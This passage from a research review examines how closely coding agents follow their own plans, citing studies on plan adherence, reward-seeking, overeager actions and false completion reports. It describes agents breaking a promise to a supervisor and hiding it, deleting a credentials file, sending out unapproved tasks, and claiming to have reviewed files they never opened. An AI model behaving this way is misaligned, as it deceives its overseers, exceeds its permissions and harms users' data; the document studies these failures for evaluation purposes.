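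Pres and colleagues warn that a model could satisfy a consistency term by becoming overly cautious, and that the training could make models harmfully rigid. Their paper argues for the approach but includes no experiment on plans. One of their examples, however, suggests a way to reward better forecasts without rewarding rigid execution. A model estimates its probability of answering a question correctly, and training scores the estimate against the model's success rate over repeated attempts, giving the best score when the two match.

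A coding agent could give a probability for each file it might change. Suppose it changes models.py in five of ten runs from the same plan. A penalty of (q − 0.5)², where q is the forecast probability, is then zero for a forecast of 50% and 0.25 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Applying this penalty only to the plan would leave the agent free to change course during execution, and vague wording would not reduce the penalty.

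### Knowing which tools to use, and using them

Some evidence suggests that reasoning-trained models are better at acting on the task requirements they identify. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required outside tools, such as a source of live weather data, some required none, and some were mixed. In one setting, the model named the tools it would need without carrying out the task. In the other, it did the task while the researchers recorded which tools it called.

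On tasks that required tools, the standard version of Qwen3-235B knew the right tools but failed to use them correctly in 43.9% of cases, and did the reverse in 1.3%. The gap was therefore 42.6 percentage points. In the reasoning version it was only 2.0 points. The following table counts only the tasks for which a model had named the right tools, or had correctly said that it needed none, and gives the share in which its tool use was then wrong:

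| Model | Tools required: standard version | Tools required: reasoning version | No tools needed: standard version | No tools needed: reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 4% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 7% | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 6% | 79% | 94% |

The reasoning versions were more likely to make the calls they had correctly identified as necessary, but no better at refraining from unnecessary ones. The 22% figure is shaky because the standard Qwen3-235B correctly identified only about 32 tasks as needing no tools. Not all reasoning models had a smaller gap than the standard Qwen3-235B on the tasks that required tools. DeepSeek-R1's was larger, at 44.5 points.

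If the same pattern holds for coding plans, reasoning-trained agents may omit fewer planned steps but still add commands their plans didn't call for. The parallel is loose because the model named its tools in a separate setting, which tests whether it can forecast its tool use rather than whether it follows a plan in its context. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, since the reasoning versions think before acting. In the file-lock study, letting the same model reason before each command was enough to prevent most violations.

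### What the model believes the grader rewards

A model might keep to its plan because the plan is useful, or because it expects a grader to check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to tell such reasons apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes a grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

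The researchers applied the method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The share of runs in which it broke the promise was:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
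|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference also grew in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The trend was weaker and less consistent on an evaluation that used ordinary programming exercises. The researchers checked whether later versions had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the increase.

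A promise not to use a tool is much like a line in an approved plan. In one run, the late version reasoned that it would promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway. It did so, and didn't tell the user that it had broken the promise. The promise served to get past the supervisor, and a plan that a model writes mainly to win approval could work the same way. But the experiment was designed so that the model couldn't both keep the promise and complete the task. Usually, carrying out a sensible plan is also a good way to pass the tests, so a reward-seeking agent would have no reason to abandon it.

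These versions of o3 also never became products, and the study doesn't measure whether any model follows its own plans. Its results still give evaluators who do measure this a reason to compare runs that mention plan-following with otherwise identical runs that don't. An agent that detects it is being scored on keeping to its plan may keep to it more closely than in ordinary work, where it may act as if only the tests count.

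## How closely recorded work follows stated steps and task lists

Oota and colleagues tested fairly directly whether coding agents carry out plans they wrote themselves. As noted earlier, only 12% to 25% of their runs on GitHub issues completed every step in order when nothing held the agent to its plan. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three benchmarks together, but its detailed results for GitHub issues go lower.) The rate depended heavily on the length of the plan:

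| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 33.4% | 47.9% | 33.3% |
| 4 to 5 | 25.6% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| 6 to 7 | 15.5% | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| 8 to 10 | 21.2% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| More than 10 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The agents did badly even on short plans, which give them fewer chances to fail than long ones. Even if every plan in the first row had three steps, the success rate per step would be only about 69% to 78%. The models are fairly small and open-weight, so leading commercial agents may well do better.

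Some of these failures probably happened because the agent ran out of actions, not because it departed from its plan. The harness ended each run after 24 actions. On simulated household chores, Oota and colleagues also used a stricter harness that made the agent work through its plan without revising it. The agent then completed 86% to 93% of the steps within the limit, but finished the whole plan on only 54% to 73% of the tasks.

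Having the plan in context also had little effect on how many GitHub issues the agents fixed. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 38.4% without a plan and 36.0% with one. Qwen3.6-35B improved from 17.9% to 22.3%, and Gemma-4-26B stayed at about 13%. When the harness broke the plan into subgoals and gave each one to a separate worker, all three did better, fixing 44.2%, 33.0% and 29.0% respectively. That harness changed much more than how closely the agent followed its plan, so these gains aren't evidence that closer adherence itself helps.

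Liu and colleagues' bug-fixing experiments, in which people wrote the plan, suggest some reasons why agents skip steps. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easier issues, where the bug report probably contained enough information to locate the fault, and it followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan more closely than failed ones. DeepSeek-R1 also missed steps because malformed tool calls led to repeated errors and ended its runs early. This happened on 349 issues when the researchers removed bug reproduction from the plan.

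Agents may also follow some kinds of instruction much more reliably than others. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* used scripts to check agents' real commits against the instructions in their projects' context files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into ones they followed consistently and ones they never followed. If the same is true of plans, an average adherence rate could mislead users. An agent that always runs the tests and never updates the documentation would score 50% on those two steps, but a user who had worked with it for a week could predict what it would do on each.

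### What users of commercial products report

A user on Cursor's forum describes similar failures in the post *Plans not being executed faithfully in auto mode*. One plan, which the user considered correct, was to reproduce a bug on a local machine before fixing it, but the agent skipped that step. In another case, the user told the agent to do the first few steps and then wait while the user did some work by hand, but the agent carried on. The user says that waiting works when Claude is the agent, but not in Cursor's auto mode, which picks the model for the user. That mode is unrelated to Claude Code's permission mode of the same name.

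The forum post shows a departure from the plan that most scoring methods would miss, because an agent that fails to wait may still change exactly the files in the plan. It cannot show how common the problem is. Users who want an agent to stop at some point would be safer ending the approved plan there and giving the remaining steps later.

A reply in another thread on the same forum, *Plan mode triggers code changes*, says it is a known issue that Cursor's planning mode sometimes starts changing code, with several models and setups. It recommends starting a new chat before planning, because the model is more likely to lose track of the restriction on editing code in a long conversation. In these cases the agent acts before the user has approved anything, so it has no approved plan to depart from.

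Agents don't always tell the user when they depart from a written procedure. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each carried out a specified analysis of simulated data from the Einstein Telescope, a planned gravitational-wave detector. The procedure didn't quite match the computers it ran on. Claude Code corrected three mismatches without telling the operator and continued, while Codex stopped three times to report corrections before applying them.

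In a second run, Claude Code raised a limit on a model's output from 4,096 to 16,000 tokens on its own initiative. The resulting draft paper was much more complete, at 35 kilobytes instead of 26. An operator might welcome this change, or might have set the limit to control costs. These are only two runs, and neither agent had proposed the procedure as its own plan. Still, they suggest that the smoother of two runs can be the one that follows the written procedure less closely, since an agent that never stops to report a change causes no interruptions.

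### From a thought to the next action

Agents' actions match their stated intentions far more closely over a single step. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined 120 trajectories, 40 from each of three older agents that were fixing bugs or resolving issues. The trajectories contained 2,822 rounds of thought, action and result. The researchers judged whether each action logically followed from the thought just before it. For example, an action follows if the agent writes that it needs to see where a function is used and then searches for calls to that function.

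| Agent | Average rounds per run | Actions matching the thought: successful runs | Failed runs | All runs | Chance that every action matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 34 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 62% |
| OpenHands | 29 | 99.0% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 39% |
| AutoCodeRover | 6 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that each run has the average length and that each action has the same independent chance of matching its thought. For OpenHands, it is 0.968²⁹, or about 0.39. A match rate of nearly 97% per step therefore implies that most runs of that length contain at least one mismatch.

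The assumption of independence seems reasonable for RepairAgent. The calculation gives 62% of runs without mismatches, and Bouzenia and Pradel found none in 27 of 40 runs, or 68%. They found mismatches in 1 of the 10 successful runs and 12 of the 30 failed ones.

RepairAgent's failed runs contained mismatches more often than its successful ones (40% against 10%), but this may be partly because they were much longer, averaging 40 rounds against 22. If every action had the same 98.6% chance of a match, about 43% of the longer runs and 27% of the shorter ones would contain a mismatch. With only ten successful runs, their figure could easily be as low as 10% by chance. Mismatches can at least cause delay. On one bug, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The correct patch was available by round 6, but the confusion lasted until round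 38.

A run could depart completely from the original plan even if every action matched its thought. An agent writes each thought after seeing the latest results, so the thought may already reflect a change of plan. In OpenHands, 8.1% of thoughts changed direction from the previous one, and this happened at least once in 34 of the 40 runs. In one run, the agent spent six rounds reading about one part of the Django web framework, then switched to reproducing the bug. That change was sensible, and the action that followed could still match the new thought.

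The 39% figure therefore does not estimate how often OpenHands would complete a plan. An agent can abandon its plan without any mismatch between thought and action, and a mismatched action may still be one the plan called for. Bouzenia and Pradel limited their labels to neighboring steps because links between distant steps are hard to label consistently. Like the similar result from poker, theirs is weak evidence about anything beyond the next action.

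### Nine task lists in ordinary work

Abdo and Brom's audit of their own work with Claude Code covers much longer task lists than these experiments. The agents completed 288 of the 581 tasks on its nine lists. Two book revisions account for 291 of the 293 unfinished tasks. The users had interrupted one revision, and the other was still in progress when the study ended. On the remaining seven lists, the agents completed 225 of 227 tasks.

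An unfinished task counts as an omission only if the agent skips it and moves on, or declares the work complete without it. Counting all 293 tasks as omissions would treat the plans as wrong about work that nobody had yet attempted. Excluding them also has drawbacks, because users presumably expected to get through more of the list, and the record does not show how well the agent would have followed the later tasks.

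In this workflow, each task came with a list of files the agent could change. The main agent gave the task to a new subagent, the executor, along with a standard paragraph telling it to stay within that list. The main agent's checks for undeclared changes, described earlier, flagged 11 cases in 247, and it handled them in different ways:

| Cause | Flagged checks | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
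| Users: they apparently asked the main agent to do something outside the task list | 3 | Work continued each time |
| Environment: a cloud-sync program changed or added files | 6 | Three checks stopped the work. In two cases, work stopped because a task failed its own test. In the last, the main agent deleted the files without asking |
| Planned command: it rebuilt files that its task had not listed | 1 | Work continued |
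| Executor: it ran a syntax check on its own initiative | 1 | The check stopped the work, and the users approved deleting the leftover files |

The users' requests made the task list out of date, so the main agent had to choose between obeying the users and keeping to the list. Running the planned command was not a departure either, since the task required it. The mistake was in the file list, which left out a side effect. Only the syntax check was clearly an addition by the executor that nobody had asked for or planned.

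One in 247 is still not a fair estimate of how often the agents departed from the plan. A check of file names cannot detect unplanned work inside a declared file, and on one project the executor refactored code that nobody had asked it to change. The logs also contain 154 entries recording departures of all kinds, which Abdo and Brom did not classify. The main agent sometimes recorded an undeclared change as clean. At least three times, it took a new file inventory that included changes made outside any task, so later checks could not detect those changes.

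The main agent judged its own checks, which seriously weakens the evidence. Abdo and Brom cannot repeat most of the checks, because only 38 inventories survive, and those cover whole rounds of work rather than individual blocks. They also designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code did much of the analysis of logs it had written itself.

The study also has no comparison group. The executor may have kept to its files because of the lists, because of the standard paragraph, or because these tasks gave it little reason to touch anything else. Abdo and Brom would have needed similar runs without the lists and checks to tell which. They do not claim that these controls prevented anything.

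Strict adherence also meant that problems the executor noticed could go unfixed. The workflow told the executor to record any problem outside its task and leave it alone, and the logs contain 430 such notes. During one book revision, the executor noted in four separate tasks that the text of a chapter never referred to two of its figures. The main agent copied each note into the log, but nobody acted on them until the users noticed the problem while reading the chapter. Users who hold an agent strictly to its plan lose much of the benefit of having it look at the code if they don't read what it reports along the way.

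### Specifications that go out of date

A plan is usually no longer needed once the agent finishes the work, but teams often keep specifications much longer. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to these specifications, using interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and the files in 266 active public repositories. Most interviewees said their specifications and code no longer matched.

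Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that code can come to differ from its specification. Suppose a specification requires a website to log users out after 30 minutes. If the agent writes code that waits 60 minutes, that is implementation drift, which counts as a departure here. If the agent follows the specification but the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, that is spec decay. In that case, the specification predicted the agent's work correctly and became wrong afterward. Someone who compared the specification with the code a year later could easily blame the agent for the team's change.

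The details that make a specification useful for predicting an agent's work may also make it go out of date sooner. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to judge a sample of 1,000 documents, and estimate that 77.6% of specifications include some detail about how to build the software. Three-quarters of those name things such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. A reader can check these details against the agent's edits, but reorganizing the code can make them wrong even if the program's behavior stays the same. Makers of these tools mostly advise keeping such details in a separate design or task document.

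It isn't clear how quickly specifications become outdated in practice. In the repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, but this count may miss some updates because the recorded histories don't follow a file when someone moves it. OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, moves the specification for every completed change into an archive. Other files may have needed no updates because the behavior they describe hasn't changed. To measure how quickly specifications become outdated, researchers would have to compare them with the code over time.

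Practitioners mostly described checking specifications against code when they completed a change. OpenSpec, for instance, has a command that checks the implementation against the specification for that change. This can catch implementation drift but not decay, which happens later. Agarwal and colleagues did not establish whether any of the tools checks that the specification and code still agree after the work is done. Some practitioners had built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by agents or automated tests of the whole program. These were costly and sometimes unreliable, and one person said that a verification command worked only about half the time.

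A check that finds a disagreement also can't show which side is wrong. In the logout example, someone has to know whether the team now wants 30 minutes or 60. If the same agent wrote the specification, the code and the tests, all three may agree because they contain the same misunderstanding. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, which define correct behavior, even if agents write everything else.

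An outdated document can do harm when an agent uses it for the next task. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, on 40 projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Claude Code's choices matched the existing code only 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's matched it 0.8% of the time. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The researchers then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

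Adding one sentence to make the agents follow the code raised the rates to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI, and Codex CLI no longer rewrote existing code. In every run with the added sentence, both agents also reported the conflicts they found. The outdated file contained standing instructions rather than a plan, so the results are indirect evidence about plans. But anyone who read the file could have predicted many of the agents' bad choices. Users who ask an agent to resume an old plan should probably have it check the plan against the current code first.

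### Keeping a plan current

Anthropic's lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, recommends a plan that names the files that will change, the order of the work and the tests. The engineers then save the approved version in the repository as plan.md, so that the work can be checked against it at later stages. This protects the original plan from later rewriting, but the team also needs a way to record legitimate changes so that it knows what it currently wants.

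File lists are a practical place to start because a program can automatically compare them with the changes. The lists need to include files that commands will create or rebuild, and the check's maintainers need to make it account for outside programs that write to the folder. Abdo and Brom suggest two changes to their own check, neither of which they have tested. The first is to compare the contents of files, since the check relied on sizes and modification times and raised an alarm when the sync program merely reset the dates on two scripts. The second is to have ordinary software run the check and enforce any stop, so that the model cannot continue past it or alter the result.

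An approved amendment can cover work that the original plan missed. Suppose the agent adding password resets discovers that it must also change models.py. It could stop, explain why, and ask the user to add that file and the related steps to the plan. If the user agrees before the edit, the change counts as an announced departure from the original plan, and the amended plan becomes a second prediction of what the agent will do.

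The users must actually have given their approval. When Abdo and Brom's main agent took an ambiguous reply as consent to add four tasks, it asked a separate reviewing agent to audit them. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved the tasks. Within two minutes, the main agent edited the tasks and sent them out for execution without asking the users. The users later objected and ordered it to reverse the work, and the next check flagged the reversal as an undeclared change. The agent could probably have avoided all of this by listing the four tasks and explicitly asking the users to approve them.

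Software can enforce some of these rules. Abdo and Brom cite Maxim Nikolaev's Claim Plane, in which each agent declares the changes it intends to make. The system keeps numbered versions of that declaration and blocks any undeclared change that passes through it. But the reliability of such a system depends on the approvals it receives. Abdo and Brom also cite Adam Manji's study of a startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under that rule, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

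Users may also stop reviewing amendments if the system interrupts them too often. While Abdo and Brom used the workflow to write their paper, the sync program set off two alarms unrelated to the agent's work. After the first, they told the agent to resume without asking them at each step, and after the second it continued under the same instruction.

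## Extra work, skipped steps and inaccurate reports of completion

An agent may take actions that its approved plan didn't mention, skip planned steps, or do steps out of order. Its final report may also describe the work inaccurately, and the errors are easy to miss if the report matches the plan.

An evaluator can find extra edits, and notice missing planned ones, by reading the diff. But a skipped test run or a false claim to have read a file may leave no trace in the repository, so the evaluator also needs the log of the agent's commands and tool calls. The largest studies of extra work, skipped steps and inaccurate reports compare agents' work with users' requests, not with the agents' own plans, so they are indirect evidence about how well plans predict what agents do.

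### Doing more than the user asked

An unplanned edit lowers a plan's recall, but many unplanned actions are harmless. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran a repository's existing tests, a useful practice that the standard bug-fixing plan didn't include. Users have more reason to worry about actions they would have refused if the agent had asked.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Overeager-Gen, a benchmark of such actions. It counts an action as overeager if the user's request did not authorize it, even implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads a sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are trash, two are ordinary project files, and the fifth, .env.old, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of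 the credentials for a live system.

A cautious agent would delete the two trash files and ask about the other three. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A test that checked only whether the trash was gone would have counted this run as a success. Checking the run against a vague plan would be little better, since deleting .env.old arguably fits a plan to "remove leftover files." If the plan had named the two trash files, the other three deletions would clearly be additions.

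Overeager-Gen logs shell commands and calls to the agent's built-in tools, and compares the files before and after each run. It then applies fixed rules to determine whether the agent overstepped. When a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, the rules had flagged every overeager run, but 24% of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all involving one type of scenario.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to tell the agent what it may do. They wrote two versions of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a statement of the scope of the user's consent. With Claude Code as the agent, the overeager runs were:

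| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

With GLM-4.6, removing the statement made the result worse in 13 scenarios and better in none. If the statement made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (½)¹³, or about 0.00024.

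The size of the effect is much less certain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, they also varied the style of the prompt, the files and the number of distractions. Stating the scope then changed the rate by only 2.6 percentage points with Claude Code and GLM-4.6. Results on the smaller set also varied with the random seed. With MiniMax-M2.7 and no scope statement, the rate was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another.

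The product a model runs in also seems to affect its behavior. On the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as asking before it continues. They ran the agents without permission classifiers like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which might have blocked some of these actions.

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 10,000 runs of four agents, each tested with five models. They found overeager behavior in 19.51% of the runs. The rate ranged from 4.80% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to 57.20% for GLM-5 in OpenHands.

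SNARE searches for scenarios that make agents overstep, so the 19.51% figure does not estimate how often they do so in ordinary use. It sorts scenarios into 120 groups by the kind of overreach they invite and how the user grants or withholds permission. As results come in, it updates its estimate of how often each group triggers overreach and gives more runs to the groups with high rates. It also adds one or two nudges toward overreach to each scenario.

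The two studies also had different results for OpenHands, which had the lowest rates in the first and the highest single rate in the second. They used different models and scenarios, and SNARE's rules also flag unrequested file additions and deletions. In SNARE, the choice of agent product explained 56% of the variation in rates, the choice of model explained 21%, and particular combinations of product and model explained the rest. There is good reason to think the product matters, but these results don't establish which product is safest.

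In one of SNARE's scenarios, the user asks the agent to move a database to a new design. In an example with four pairs of agent and model, every agent copied the live database's credentials into the script instead of referring to a variable that held them. A comparison of file names would miss this. If an agent planned to write migration.sql and then wrote exactly that file, the plan would have perfect precision and recall, so an evaluator would have to read the edit to find the credentials.

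An agent could write limits into its plan, for example that it will delete scratch.tmp and .DS_Store and leave everything else alone. Those limits might work like the scope statement in Overeager-Gen, but neither study tested this.

Limits that the agent writes in its own plan may work less well than limits stated by the user. The agent would have to infer them, which it did badly when the user left them out. An agent that mistook .env.old for trash would list it for deletion, though a user who read the plan carefully could object before losing the file. The agent might also ignore a limit it had written. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, o3 often broke an explicit promise not to use a tool.

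Researchers could test whether stating limits in a plan reduces overeager behavior by running the same scenarios with an approved plan that states limits, with the same plan minus the limits, and with no plan. If stated limits helped, the first condition would have the fewest overeager runs. They would also need to check that the agents still finished their tasks, since an agent could avoid overstepping by doing very little.

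### Skipping steps or changing their order

A skipped edit lowers the plan's precision, but a skipped command is harder to detect. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* gives the example of an instruction to run the linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes. The changed files don't show whether the agent ran it.

That study could therefore test only instructions that leave evidence in commits. Agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions and never followed 37.3%. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could only count as always or never followed. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% either always or never.

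Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, examined agents' trajectories as well as their diffs to check steps that leave no trace in the files. For 358 tasks from real repositories, they automatically generated constraints like those developers give, such as changing only certain folders, reproducing a bug before fixing it, and reporting which commands the agent ran. They tested 19 configurations, using ten models and two harnesses.

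The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints. It satisfied every constraint on only 19.0% of tasks, also the highest share of any configuration. It completed 43.6% of tasks, as judged by the repositories' own tests, so on at least 24.6% of tasks it produced working code but failed at least one constraint.

As with Oota and colleagues' strict rule, a task fails if any one item fails. With about 9.6 items per task, if the agent passed each item independently at its average rate of 69%, it would pass them all only about 3% of the time. It did much better, partly because some tasks have fewer items and probably also because its failures tended to fall on the same tasks.

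Some of the constraints may have been impossible to satisfy. Five engineers who audited the constraints from 50 tasks judged 94% of the constraints feasible. If the other 6% were spread randomly across tasks, nearly 40% of tasks would contain at least one impossible constraint.

ANCHOR also has 600 items that test relations between constraints. An AND relation requires the agent to satisfy all the constraints it joins. A PRIORITY relation puts two constraints in conflict and requires the agent to uphold the more important one. A THEN relation requires the agent to satisfy two constraints in the right order.

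Suppose a developer asks an agent to reproduce a bug with a new test and then fix it. An agent that fixes the bug first and writes the test afterward fails the THEN item, even if it ends up with the same files. Only a record of when the agent took each action would reveal the mistake.

Opus 4.8 passed 63.7% of the relation items, but these are also harder to score. ANCHOR's language-model judge agreed with human engineers less on THEN and PRIORITY items (kappa 0.69) than on items that a simple rule could settle (kappa 0.86). About a quarter of all disagreements were about whether the agent had acted in the right order, and the judge tended to pass runs that the engineers failed. In another fifth, the agent had acknowledged a constraint in its final report without acting on it, and the judge was again more lenient. The scores may therefore overstate how well agents keep to an order.

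Across 14 configurations, agents averaged 66.6% on constraints that limited what they could change, 50.1% on workflow constraints and 41.0% on reporting constraints. An agent can often stay within a limit by doing less, but it has to remember to run a check or report a result. If the same pattern holds for plans, the files a plan lists will predict what the agent does more reliably than the checks it lists.

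Developers' constraints are only a proxy for an agent's own plan. Agents might follow their own plans more often, because a plan probably includes many steps the agent would take anyway, whereas a developer's constraints may conflict with its habits. They might also follow their plans less often. An agent may plan a step before it knows enough to see that the step won't work, whereas ANCHOR's constraints are not supposed to block the task. The agent may also treat a developer's constraint as an order and its own plan as a rough guide. The 70.1% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent will carry out a step it proposed.

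### Reporting work that the agent did not do

An agent's final report can be compared with its plan and its actions. If the agent skips a planned step and admits it in the report, the user learns about the omission, but too late to object beforehand. If the agent falsely claims to have done the step, the report matches the plan, but neither matches what the agent did.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Of these, 22.58% were labeled as inaccurate self-reporting and 10.20% as overreach, though an episode could have more than one label. The most common label was violation of an explicit constraint, at 38.33%.

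In a typical inaccurate report, the agent says that a feature works or an upload succeeded, and the developer replies that this is wrong. In 27.56% of these cases, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint. For example, it might report that it had met a condition when a required file was missing, which is much like marking a planned step as done when it wasn't. A common form of overreach was treating a question about the code as permission to change it.

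These percentages are shares of the episodes with visible pushback, not of all sessions. The 22.58% is about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, less than 18% of the sessions in the study would contain one. The real share is probably lower, since a long session can contain several.

However, the count leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice or handled without comment, so the study can't establish how often agents misreport their work. It may also miss the reports that mislead users most, because a convincing false report gives the developer no reason to object.

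Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became less frequent per user message. This growth may partly reflect the spread of command-line agents, since such reports were more common in their sessions. The growth was not statistically significant within either command-line or code-editor sessions alone.

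A controlled experiment can catch false reports that no user complains about. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models review tasks such as checking 240 mathematical proofs or auditing the code of a billing service. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete reviews, they told the user the following:

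| What the agent told the user | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| The review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two groups, which the researchers call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one proof but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read only 74 of the proofs line by line, and described a large group of unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

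The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent what is in it. If its plan had been to examine every module, an evaluator who searched the log for a command that covered all 221 would have wrongly marked that step as done.

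Smyth and colleagues also tested whether making agents delegate parts of the review to subagents helped. Out of 600 runs in each condition, 342 were incomplete when the agent had to work alone and 195 when it had to delegate. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reviews fell by about a third, from 276 to 183, because many more reviews were complete.

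These rates probably don't apply to everyday coding, because the researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, and simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims. The agents also had no written plan to follow and no code to change. False claims about edits should be easier to catch, because the diff shows whether an edit was made.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish their work, though they did not test this. They note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its actions on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

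### Checking a ticked list against the record

Suppose the agent that is adding password resets to a website finishes with every item on its list ticked. An evaluator compares the list with the diff and the log. The details here are invented:

| Planned step | Agent's list | Changed files | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the existing tests before editing anything | Ticked | No evidence | The agent first ran them after three edits |
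| Create tokens.py | Ticked | The file exists | The agent created it |
| Read every file that uses the old login code | Ticked | No evidence | The agent opened 4 of 11 |
| None | Not mentioned | No evidence | The agent read a file of live passwords |

The diff shows that the agent created tokens.py, but it doesn't show the other three problems. The list obscures two of them and omits the third, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the agent had followed its plan perfectly.

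Asking the agent whether it completed each step would not be an independent check, and Abdo and Brom's workflow has the same weakness. A second agent may not help either if it sees only the first agent's report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses a sounder method. It compares what an agent tells the user with a time-ordered record of the agent's tool calls, and it distinguishes misleading reports from honest reports of failure.

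Ticked boxes are therefore useful as a list of claims to check against the agent's edits and commands, but they can't replace that check. Ordinary software can compare file lists, search the log for the planned tests in the right order, and compare the files the agent opened with those it said it would read. A person still needs to look at edits to sensitive files, even when the plan named those files.
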